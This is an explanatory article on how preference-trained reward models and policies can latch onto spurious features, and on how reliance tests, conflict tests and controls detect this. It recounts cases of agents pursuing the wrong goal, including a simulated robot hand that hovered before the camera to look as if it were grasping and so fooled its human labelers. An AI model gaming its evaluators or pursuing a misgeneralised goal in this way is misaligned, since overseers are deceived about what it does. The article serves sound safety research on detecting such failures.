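# Testing whether a preference-trained policy relies on the intended features

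## Why preference data can leave the deciding feature open

Preference-based training teaches an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, by showing people pairs of its behaviours and asking which is better. It suits tasks that people can judge at a glance but would struggle to define in a formula, such as a tidy backflip. However, a person's choice shows which behaviour they preferred, and only indirectly why. If every good behaviour in the training data also involved something irrelevant, such as a red object, the agent may learn to base its actions on the red object. Good results in training can hide this problem, because the agent will behave well as long as red objects accompany good behaviour, and will start behaving badly when they no longer do.

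An agent's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each step the agent takes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Preference-based training replaces this function with a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's judgements, and produces a *preference-trained policy*. The *intended feature* is the property of the situation that people meant the agent's choice to depend on. A *spurious correlate* is a property that accompanied the intended feature in the training data but didn't matter to anyone.

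### How comparisons become a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version of the method, which runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its total score from the current reward model. In the second, software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person, who marks one as better, marks them as equal or declares them impossible to compare. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The loop needs little human time. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give.

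*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that each comparison conveys at most one bit of information. Nine hundred comparisons therefore convey at most 900 bits about what the person wants, and a neural network can usually fit them in many different ways.

To turn choices into scores, the method needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward of clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

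P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp r(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.881, and a difference of 4 gives 0.982.

Training looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices were most probable. If people's choices are independent of one another, their joint probability is a product over all the comparisons in the data, called the likelihood:

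L(r) = ∏ exp r(preferred clip) / [exp r(preferred clip) + exp r(other clip)]

Christiano and colleagues minimised cross-entropy, which, ties aside, is the negative logarithm of this product, so minimising it selects the same reward model as maximising the product. The product includes the scores and choices but not the reasons for them. Two reward models that produce the same score differences on the training pairs have exactly the same likelihood, whatever features they use.

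### A worked example: size and colour

Hwang and colleagues describe a user who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one. The user always chooses the large red box, so a reward model can fit all the data from colour alone.

A version with two weights makes the ambiguity exact. Let size be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let the reward for picking up a box be

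r = w₁ × size + w₂ × colour

The large red box scores w₁ + w₂ and the small blue box scores 0. Suppose the user occasionally chooses by mistake, and picks the large red box in 982 of 1,000 comparisons. The likelihood is highest when the model gives that choice a probability of 0.982, which happens when w₁ + w₂ ≈ 4. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so any split between w₁ and w₂ with that sum fits equally well.

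| Weights (size, colour) | Large red over small blue, as in training | Large blue over small red, colours swapped | Large red over small red, colour held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| (3, 1) | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| (1, 3) | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.500 |

Each number is the probability that a reward model assigns to the user choosing the larger box. The five models are indistinguishable in the training column, but with the colours swapped their probabilities range from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Weights of (6, −2), which penalise red, would fit the training comparisons just as well.

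Since the data do not determine which of these the model learns, the result in this example depends on the arithmetic of the learning algorithm. Gradient descent, the usual way of fitting such models, changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two boxes. Size and colour differ by the same amount in every pair, so the two weights always move together, and a model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2). Now suppose that an engineer records red as 3 instead of 1, changing the units but not the preferences. The colour weight then changes more than the size weight at every step, and the same procedure ends with size contributing 0.4 to the score of a large red box and colour contributing 3.6. The probability of choosing the large blue box over the small red one drops from 0.5 to 0.04.

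A handful of comparisons in which the features disagree would distinguish between these weights. When the user chooses between a large blue box and a small red one, the score difference is w₁ − w₂. If the user picks the large blue box at the same rate as before, then w₁ − w₂ = 4, and together with w₁ + w₂ = 4 this leaves only (4, 0). If the user sees five such pairs and picks the large box each time, that outcome is about 29 times as probable under weights of (4, 0) as under (2, 2), and about 38,000 times as probable as under (1, 3). A thousand more comparisons of the original kind, without these five, would leave both ratios at exactly 1.

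Pairs that differ only in size also help, but less. Five choices of a large red box over a small red one favour (4, 0) over (2, 2) by a factor of only 1.7, because a model that splits its weight evenly also scores the larger box higher when the colours match. When comparisons are expensive, it makes sense to choose the ones that remove the most ambiguity. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) builds a method on that principle.

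Two features rarely agree perfectly outside toy examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general condition that every combination of the factors behind people's choices must have some chance of appearing in the data. Separating the effects of two factors is impossible if they always move together, and takes a great deal of data if they nearly always do.

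Their experiment used language model responses graded from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preference labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, and varied how strongly the two grades correlated in training. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two grades favored different responses, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The natural correlation in their data set is 0.63, so correlation of this kind is ordinary in preference data. This is a milder case than the boxes because both grades affected the label, and the models only had to learn the right proportions.

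More data also cannot remove all of the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what comparisons can determine with unlimited data and people whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Comparisons between all the behaviours possible in an environment determine the reward for everything that can happen there, but not for events that cannot. If people compare only complete runs from the usual starting points, the reward is also undetermined in situations those runs cannot reach. So if the training environment contains no small red boxes, even unlimited comparisons will not determine the reward for picking one up. Skalse and colleagues note that when such a reward is used in an environment with very different reachable situations, its values there depend mostly on the learning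 algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to settle on some fits rather than others. In the box example, the choice of 3 rather than 1 for red was an inductive bias.

### Two routes to the wrong feature

Colour can influence the robot's behaviour through the reward model or the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) treats these as separate problems, and they need separate fixes.

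A reward model with weights of (1, 3) gives a reward of 3 for picking up a small red box and 1 for picking up a large blue one. Reinforcement learning, working correctly, will then produce a policy that fetches the small red box, even if every label in the data was correct. The correlated feature can even be a consequence of the right behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts an example from earlier work in which a dashboard light comes on whenever a human driver brakes, and a system learning from that driver comes to reward braking when the light is on.

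Optimisation then tends to worsen the effects of a faulty reward model. The learning algorithm searches for whatever scores highest, which can lead it to situations absent from the comparisons, where nothing has constrained the scores.

In an early case with real human labels, the preferences left the deciding feature open because of what the labelers could see. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post on the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The labelers saw flat video, in which a hand hovering in front of the object looked much like a hand closing on it, so they rewarded the appearance of grasping.

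With the robot hand, unlike the boxes, the labels themselves followed the correlate. A user who sees a large blue box beside a small red one will point to the large one and correct the error. People watching the robot hand through the same camera would have kept approving, however many clips they compared. OpenAI's researchers therefore added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post describes the episode briefly, with an animation but no measurements, so the episode serves here as a historical illustration. Casper and colleagues still use it as their example of what goes wrong when evaluators see only part of the situation.

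Now suppose that the preference data did include conflicting pairs and the reward model learned the correct weights, (4, 0). Reinforcement learning takes place in simulated rooms that each hold one large red box and one small blue box. A policy that heads for the large box earns 4 in each room, and so does one that heads for the red box. Because the algorithm ranks policies by reward and these two earn the same, inductive bias again determines which one it produces. The policy could easily learn to follow colour, since a single pixel can show it, while a box's apparent size changes with distance. The reward model usually plays no further part after training, so a robot that learned to follow colour would fetch a small red box over a large blue one without being corrected.

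In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term for a system that does well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. They stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the problem to the same kind of ambiguity as in the boxes, because the agent doesn't meet situations that distinguish the two goals until after training. Game-playing agents have failed in this way even with a correct reward.

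The reward model and the policy need different repairs because their ambiguity comes from different data. Adding conflicting pairs to the comparisons fixes the reward model. Fixing the policy requires conflicting rooms during reinforcement learning, and these help only if the reward is already right. With weights of (1, 3), adding rooms with swapped colours makes the policy worse, because the reward then trains it to fetch the small red box.

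### What held-out accuracy leaves out

The usual way to check a reward model is to hold out some comparisons, train on the rest and count how often the model scores the preferred behaviour higher in the held-out pairs. In the box example, all five models in the table score the large red box higher, so each agrees with the user in 98.2% of held-out pairs, the highest rate the user's own mistakes allow. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so the same features coincide in both.

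A few conflicting pairs in the held-out set would lower accuracy too little to give an engineer much reason to investigate. If one pair in a hundred has its colours swapped, the model with weights of (1, 3) gets nearly all of those wrong, and its overall accuracy falls from 98.2% to 97.2%. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, therefore define reward misidentification as occurring when the learned reward has a low error on held-out preferences but the policy that optimises it does badly by the true reward. They measured that combination in simulated robots.

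Held-out accuracy can't show whether the policy has adopted the correlate, because it is computed without running the policy. Testing the reward model on pairs that separate size from color doesn't help either. Given a large blue box and a small red one, a reward model with weights of (4, 0) on size and color always prefers the large box, as intended. But a policy trained on that reward in rooms full of large red boxes may still choose the small red one.

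Watching the policy alone will catch a wrong choice of feature if the observer sets up conditions in which the features conflict, but it won't locate the fault. Michaud and colleagues point out that when a policy fails, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. They recommend examining the learned reward directly. Human approval of the finished policy is also a weak check because, as Casper and colleagues note, the same signal trained the reward model. Evaluators will therefore tend to repeat the errors made in training, such as approving of the hovering hand.

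A fault in the reward model also does not always affect the policy's behavior. In one of Michaud and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to reach a goal block in a small grid. The reward model, which was fitted to the true reward and not to preferences, gave a high score whenever no goal block was visible in the new frame. This matched the true reward in training because the agent covers the block when it arrives. In a grid with two goal blocks, the model's scores were very inaccurate, yet policies trained on them earned almost exactly as much reward as policies trained on the true reward. An object that removed all the goal blocks would have exposed the fault, because the faulty reward would have led the agent straight to that object.

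The reward model and the policy therefore need separate tests. In the simplest pair, a tester has the reward model score a large blue box and a small red one, then puts the same two boxes in front of the robot and sees which one it picks up.

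## How a reliance test is built and what it measures

Finding out what a robot's policy depends on takes many trials, a number to summarise them, and controls that rule out other explanations. A robot that picks up the small red box once might have done so by chance, or because the large blue one was behind a chair. The summary number should measure *reliance*, which is how much the policy's choices change when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed.

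### Three kinds of test

In a *state intervention*, the tester sets one feature of the environment to a chosen value and records how the policy responds. This is easiest in a simulator, where the state is a list of variables that a program can overwrite. Researchers who study causation write this as do(size = large), to distinguish making a box large from observing that it is large. If every large box in the training rooms is red, P(pick up | large), the probability that the robot picks up a box given that it is large, will be close to 1 even for a robot that responds only to colour. But if the tester applies do(size = large) to a small blue box, which stays blue, the robot will still leave it on the floor.

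*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses the notation do(f → v; s) for setting feature f to value v in state s. The edit cuts the links from whatever normally determines the feature and keeps the links from the feature to the things it influences. One of the paper's examples is a car waiting behind another car at a traffic light. A tester may want to know whether the policy follows the light or the car ahead. If the tester turns the light green and lets the simulation run, the car ahead obeys the light and drives off, so the two cues agree again. To break the correlation, the tester has to edit the effect, which here is the movement of the car ahead.

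The same operation works on other learned networks. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) edits the state of Crafter, a survival game, while keeping the network's parameters frozen, so any change in the output must come from the edit. The output is the agent's estimate of its future reward. A higher estimate when a diamond appears would not show that the policy walks towards diamonds. Reward models for language models tend to score long responses too highly, and Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) test for this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They rewrite a response to be longer or shorter without changing its meaning, and count how often the reward model's preference between two responses flips. If more than half of the rewrites flip it, they classify the pair as biased by length.

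A *controlled distribution shift* is a test environment that differs from training in one known relation between features. The tester runs the policy through whole episodes there instead of editing single moments. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that always meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic don't cause each other, but the sun and people's daily routines affect both. A special event can still fill the roads at night. The paper contrasts this kind of change with the small random disturbances that most work on robustness considers. Slightly noisier readings of brightness and traffic will almost never produce a crowded road in the dark.

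A state intervention shows whether a feature affects the policy's choice at a given moment, while a shift shows how that dependence affects behaviour over time. A shift is less precise because, after a few steps, the policy's own actions have led it into situations that differ from training in other ways too.

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and for images they usually show the result as a heat map, called a saliency map. Many of them use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. The method reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the probability of the chosen action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies it to two cars at a junction. A road sign gives the direction of the destination,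 "right", and the distance, "10 miles". Car A follows the direction and ignores the distance. Car B turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles". Without any information, both choose at random.

Both cars always turn right when they see the whole sign, so watching them wouldn't tell them apart, but their credits differ. Each car's probability of turning right rises from 0.5 to 1. For car A, the direction receives the whole 0.5 increase, while for car B, direction and distance receive 0.25 each. These credits rest on an assumption about how each car would act with part of the sign hidden, which nobody observed. An attribution map is therefore a good source of hypotheses, and editing the game state is one way to check them, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen did for saliency maps in Atari games.

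### Two measures

The first measure compares the policy's action probabilities before and after an edit. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let s′ be the same state with one feature reset. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is

D(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π(a | s′)|

D is 0 if the edit leaves the policy's action probabilities unchanged and 1 if the policy moves all its probability to other actions. For example, a robot might go to the left box with probability 0.9 and the right box with 0.1. If swapping the boxes' colours changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, then D = ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The policy's reliance on the feature is the average of D over many states and over the values to which the tester resets the feature.

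An average over steps can hide strong reliance in a few of them. If colour completely determines the choice in 5 steps out of 100 and has no effect in the rest, the average is only 0.05, though those 5 steps may be the ones where the robot chooses a box. Gajcin and Dusparic stress that the right features also vary with the situation. In their medical example, arm pain should affect the treatment of an arm injury but not of a heart attack. They therefore test policies at critical moments, such as when a taxi is about to drop off its passenger. Researchers have partly automated the choice of which edits to try at these moments. Any average over states should come with a breakdown by situation.

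The second measure needs a *conflict test*, in which the intended feature and the spurious correlate point to different choices. Count the episodes in which the policy follows each one:

share = n(intended) / [n(intended) + n(correlate)]

This is the standard score in a long-running dispute about image classifiers, in which researchers combine, for example, the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant and record which one the network identifies. The score has the same weaknesses for policies as for classifiers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%, although the first identifies neither in 90% of images.

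How a test counts answers that match neither cue can also change the result. On the best-known set of conflict images, the classifiers that Kim, Lee and colleagues tested named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when any answer was allowed. When the scoring allowed only a preselected list of categories, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either cue rises from 16% to 40%, with the same networks and images. A report on a conflict test should therefore give separate counts for answers that match the intended feature, the correlate and neither.

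The two cues also have to be about equally easy to perceive. In some of the conflict images, people can't make out the shape under the texture. Similarly, if a robot goes for a bright red box when the large one is half hidden, its choice is only weak evidence that it relies more on color than on size.

A conflict test, even a perfectly balanced one, measures which feature the network follows when the two disagree. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish this from how much ordinary performance depends on each feature, and note that a network that follows texture may still have information about shape in its inner layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises conflict tests for forcing a two-way choice, which can leave out other cues such as colour and confuse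 the cues that stand out with those the network needs.

Another approach is to remove one feature at a time and measure how far performance falls, but a large fall can mean either strong reliance on the feature or just a destructive edit. When researchers disrupted shape and texture separately, classifiers lost more accuracy from the loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. They used an independent measure to choose settings at which both edits did similar damage to the differences between categories. Blurring then reduced performance more than warping did in all five convolutional networks they tested. The earlier conclusion that shape mattered more had depended on the strength of each edit.

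### Changed actions and changed outcomes

D describes single decisions, while users mostly care about how an episode ends. In Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example, turning left at the first junction leads to the destination by a route of the same length, so the sign can completely determine which way the car turns there without affecting the length of the trip. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), by the same researchers, had already shown that dividing credit for a policy's decisions among the features does not explain its performance.

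An edit can also change the outcome when D is small. A robot in a corridor takes the same step forward whether the next room holds a red box or a blue one, and only makes the wrong choice twenty steps later. Small changes can also add up. If an edit raises the chance of a fatal move from 0 to 1% at each step, D is only 0.01 every time, but the agent has a 63% chance of dying within 100 steps. An edit that puts the goal behind a locked door can make the policy fail even if none of its actions change.

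A tester who measures only actions may therefore flag a harmless detour as a problem, and one who measures only outcomes may blame the policy for the locked door. Recording both takes little extra work once the episodes are running.

### An invented example with its controls

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot has learned to fetch boxes in rooms that each hold one large red box and five small blue ones. People want the large box. The tester runs 100 conflict episodes in rooms with one large blue box, one small red box and four small blue boxes. The robot fetches the large box 18 times, the red box 74 times and neither 8 times.

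The share for the intended feature is 18 out of 92, or 20%. With so few episodes some of this could be luck, so the tester adds a confidence interval. The Wilson interval for a proportion p from n trials is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 18/92 and n = 92 it runs from about 13% to 29%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), fails at the extremes. If the robot had never chosen the large box, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, as though 92 episodes had settled the matter, while Wilson's gives 0 to 4%.

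A share of 20% does not rule out that the robot learned about size. To check, the tester runs another 100 episodes without the correlate, replacing the red box with a fifth small blue one. The robot now fetches the large box 60 times, with an interval of about 50% to 69%.

A score of 60 is judged against what a robot that ignored size would get. Choosing at random among six boxes, that robot would fetch the large one about 17 times in 100, so 60 is far above the baseline. If the room had held only two boxes, the baseline would have been 50, and a score of 60 would have been weak evidence that the tested robot relied on size.

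| | Large box fetched, red box present | Large box fetched, no red box |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 18 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Expected if the robot never learned size | about 5 | about 17 |
| Expected if it relies on size and ignores colour | about 60 | about 60 |
| Expected if it relies mostly on colour but can use size | well below 60 | about 60 |

The figure of 5 comes from the 26 conflict episodes in which the robot did not fetch the red box. A robot that had not learned size would have spread those episodes over the other five boxes, at most about 5 each, but this one fetched the large box in 18 of them. The results in both columns therefore count against the explanation that the policy never learned the size feature. The policy doesn't rely on size and ignore colour either, because with one red box present the robot's successes fell from 60 to 18. The remaining explanation is that the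 policy relies mostly on colour but can use size, especially when no red box is present.

It is best to measure a baseline instead of calculating it, since a wandering robot will bump into a large box more often than a small one. *CoinRun* (2023) shows how high such a baseline can be. CoinRun is a platform game, and the agent was trained on a given reward, not on preferences, with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a script that moved and jumped to the right at random. Without that baseline, the agent's result would look like partial success. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures a baseline with an invisible coin, counting how often an agent passes through the coin's location without being able to see it.

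The robot may have failed 40 times in the rooms without a red box because it recognised the large blue box but couldn't grip it. The tester can find out with a *competence check*, a control that tests whether the policy can still perform the task's skills under the test conditions. In this case, the tester puts the large blue box in a room by itself. If the robot fetches it 62 times out of 100, its earlier 60 successes were about as many as it could have managed, and the failures came from handling the box. If it fetches the box 97 times, they came from choosing what to fetch.

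Simulators allow a stricter version. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on altered versions of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and trained a separate benchmark agent on each alteration. All these agents learned from the game's score. Four of the benchmark agents earned between 74% and 94% of what the baseline agent earned in the normal game, so those versions were clearly playable. The agent trained with some enemies missing earned only 14%, so a low score in that version would be weak evidence against any other agent. Gajcin and Dusparic run a similar check by training policies that each see only some of the features. If one of these policies succeeds where the tested policy fails, the edited task was solvable. If they all fail, the edit may have made the goal unreachable.

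Another control is to train the robot several times from different random starting points, or seeds. When two features fit the data equally well, chance differences in training can determine which one the policy adopts. Suppose five runs of the same procedure give shares of 15%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 70%. Pooling about 460 decisive episodes gives 30%, with an interval of 26% to 34%, but that interval is calculated as if all the episodes came from one policy. If each run counts as a single observation, the 95% interval for the procedure's average is about 1% to 58%. Narrowing it substantially requires training more policies, because running more episodes with the same five would barely help.

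These controls still leave one other explanation open. In the rooms without a red box, the large box is also the only one that looks different from the rest, so a robot that had learned to fetch the odd one out would do well too. A room with five large blue boxes and one small blue one would distinguish the two rules. Even with that test added, the robot could be relying on a feature the tester didn't think to vary.

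### What an edit really changes

A reliance test assumes that the tester changed one feature and nothing else relevant. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts edits to image-based games into three classes, by whether they change the pixels, the game state, or the concepts the tester cares about.

A *distortion* changes only the pixels, for example by painting a grey patch over a box in the camera image. The box is still there in the simulator, and the simulator would never have rendered that image. Most saliency methods distort the image by blurring or masking parts of it, then measure the effect on the network's output. Atrey and colleagues object that the network's response to such an image may not be well defined.

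A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state of the game, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept of interest intact. For example, mirroring the room from left to right moves every box but doesn't change which one is large. If the robot makes a different choice in the mirrored room, the policy depends on position.

A *fat-hand* intervention changes the game state in a way that also alters a concept the tester meant to leave alone, like a hand too big to move one chess piece without knocking over another. Atrey and colleagues give the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. In the box rooms, enlarging a box can hide the boxes behind it and shorten the robot's path to it, so a robot that then chooses the enlarged box may be responding to distance. Moving the box back until its near side is where it was before restores the path length, but the box can still hide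 those behind it.

The class of an edit therefore depends on the question. A change of position doesn't affect a test of colour, but it invalidates a test of distance. One general advantage of editing the state rather than the pixels is that the game's own drawing process produces the image, but a state edit can still change features other than the intended one. Text edits have the same problem, since adding words to a response can easily add content. Kim, Oh and Lee therefore screened their rewrites with a classifier that checks whether the meaning has stayed the same.

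### States that the policy could never meet

A more basic objection is to editing states at all. If every large box in training was red, the policy had no chance to learn what to do with a large blue one. Its behaviour with a blue box may just reflect how the network happens to extrapolate, so it seems unfair to infer a preference for colour from it.

Designing a reliance test involves deciding which edited states count. Witty and colleagues divide states into those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could reach by acting differently, and those it could never reach from its starting point but that still obey the rules of the environment. Random pixels belong to none of these groups, and nobody would expect an agent to handle them, but it is reasonable to expect an agent to handle a valid state that it could never reach. In one of their edits to Amidar, where the player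 scores by traversing every segment of a grid, they marked a single segment as already traversed before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

They also argue that some purposes require unreachable states. An agent that stored the best action for every reachable state in a table would play perfectly from all of them. Few people would say that it had learned anything general, but no test on reachable states could show this. An outside tester has another reason to use edited states, because without the training records the tester can't know which reachable states the agent has already seen.

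But their results also give the objection some support. In the conditions where the Amidar agents did worst, they mostly stood still, and the network's internal representation of those states was far from anything in training. The agents seem to have failed because the states were unfamiliar, so their low scores are poor evidence that they relied on any particular feature. By contrast, a robot that crosses the room, goes around a large blue box and lifts a small red one still has its skills and is choosing systematically. Unlike an average score, a conflict test with a competence check can distinguish these two cases.

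Behaviour in unreachable states is also less arbitrary than the objection suggests, because training can improve it. An Amidar agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much in the edited games as the baseline agent. One explanation, from *Explore-Go* (2024), is that an agent that has practised in more of the states it can reach is less likely to have exploited correlations that hold only in some of them, which helps even with a background colour it has never seen.

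Another option is to reach the unusual state without editing anything. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) reward an agent for producing combinations that contradict a suspected link, such as one feature at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. Any state the agent reaches through its own actions must be possible in the environment. The paper uses this method to correct a model of how the environment works, not to test a policy's reliance on features, but the idea applies to both. The method can't help if the environment doesn't contain the combination being tested, such as a large blue box.

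Excluding impossible states also has a drawback, which appears in a dispute about Shapley values. To hide a feature, an attribution method must fill in values for it. It can draw values that are consistent with the visible features, which avoids impossible combinations, or draw them independently of the other features, which creates some. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first approach and present the arguments for both.

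Suppose a robot picks up red boxes and leaves blue ones, and half the boxes in training were large and red and half were small and blue. Without any information about a box, the probability that the robot picks it up is 0.5. For a large red box, learning the colour raises this to 1. If the attribution method considers only combinations of size and colour that occurred in training, learning only the size also raises it to 1, because every large box was red. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed, size and colour then get 0.25 each, although the robot ignores size. If the method instead fills in colour independently of size, it includes large blue boxes, which never occurred in training, and gives 0.5 to colour and 0 to size. The first version would give the same result for a robot that follows size, because the two robots behave differently only on combinations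 that never occurred in training.

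## Feeding, reaching and scratching robots with accurate reward models

In a simulated feeding task studied by Tien and colleagues, a robot arm learned to carry its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head, even though its reward model had ordered 97.6% of held-out pairs of behaviours correctly. They describe their paper as the first systematic study of such failures in preference-based training. The policies were preference-trained, but the preferences came from a program instead of people.

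The study has three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, an arm holds a spoon with small pieces of food and has to get them into a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with its own reward function, which the researchers treated as the true statement of what people want. In Reacher it is

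r = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the action)²

where the second term penalises forceful movements. The other two tasks also reward closeness and gentle actions, and add terms for matters such as spilled food, successful scratches and force on the person.

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced runs of varying quality by replacing a fraction of its actions with random ones, from none to all in steps of 20%. A program compared every pair of runs and labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. The largest of the three training sets had 324 runs, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. The smaller two had 7,140 and 780 pairs, and the test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

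The 52,326 comparisons contain less information than their number suggests. Comparisons without mistakes can reveal only the order of the 324 runs, which takes about 2,240 bits to specify, so each comparison contributes at most about 0.04 bits on average.

The researchers fitted a neural network to the comparisons and trained policies on its output for a million steps. They trained other policies on the true reward with the same algorithm. The table gives the results for the largest training set, averaged over three seeds.

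| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success, preference-trained / true-reward policy | Score from the learned reward, same order | Score from the true reward, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

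There were only three seeds, but in two of the tasks the averages are far enough apart to show that every preference-trained run did worse than every true-reward run. In Reacher, the preference-trained policies had an average success rate of 0.100, so no single run can have exceeded 0.30. The true-reward policies averaged 0.827, so none of their runs can have fallen below 0.48. The gap is even wider in Itch Scratching. In Feeding, one preference-trained run could have done as well as the true-reward policies.

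More data helped unevenly. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose slightly, from 4% to 10%, but the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while the reward model became more accurate.

### Whether the reward or the optimiser failed

A policy's failure alone doesn't show whether its reward or its training was at fault, and its success can hide a faulty reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to rank them A, C, B will still go to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

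Tien and colleagues separate the explanations with a short series of checks:

1. Measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. High accuracy rules out ordinary fitting problems, such as too small a network.
2. Train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and score both with the true reward. If the second does well and the first does badly, the task is learnable and something went wrong along the way.
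3. Score both policies with the learned reward.

In Reacher, the learned reward gives the bad policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The algorithm had already found a policy that scores higher than the good one, so better optimisation could not have led to the good policy, and the fault lies in the reward. The learned rewards for Feeding and Itch Scratching also score the bad policy above the good one. Scores can be compared only within a task, because each task's reward model has its own scale.

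The check gives the opposite result in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that the study covers in an appendix. With the largest training set, the preference-trained policy scored 191 under the learned reward and the true-reward policy scored 816. The algorithm had failed to find a policy that the learned reward rated much higher. The preference-trained policy succeeded in 33% of runs, against 86% for the true-reward policy, so an observer who watched only the behaviour could easily have blamed the reward. With 780 pairs, HalfCheetah showed the usual inversion (1,608 against 1,101), and with 7,140 the two scores were nearly equal. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs.

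An inversion shows that the learned reward misjudges the two policies being compared, but a stronger optimiser might find a third policy that scores higher than both and behaves quite differently. Finding no inversion doesn't show that the learned reward is accurate, because the reward may have faults that only a stronger optimiser would exploit. The check also needs a good policy for comparison, which is easy to get in a simulator with a known reward and harder to get elsewhere.

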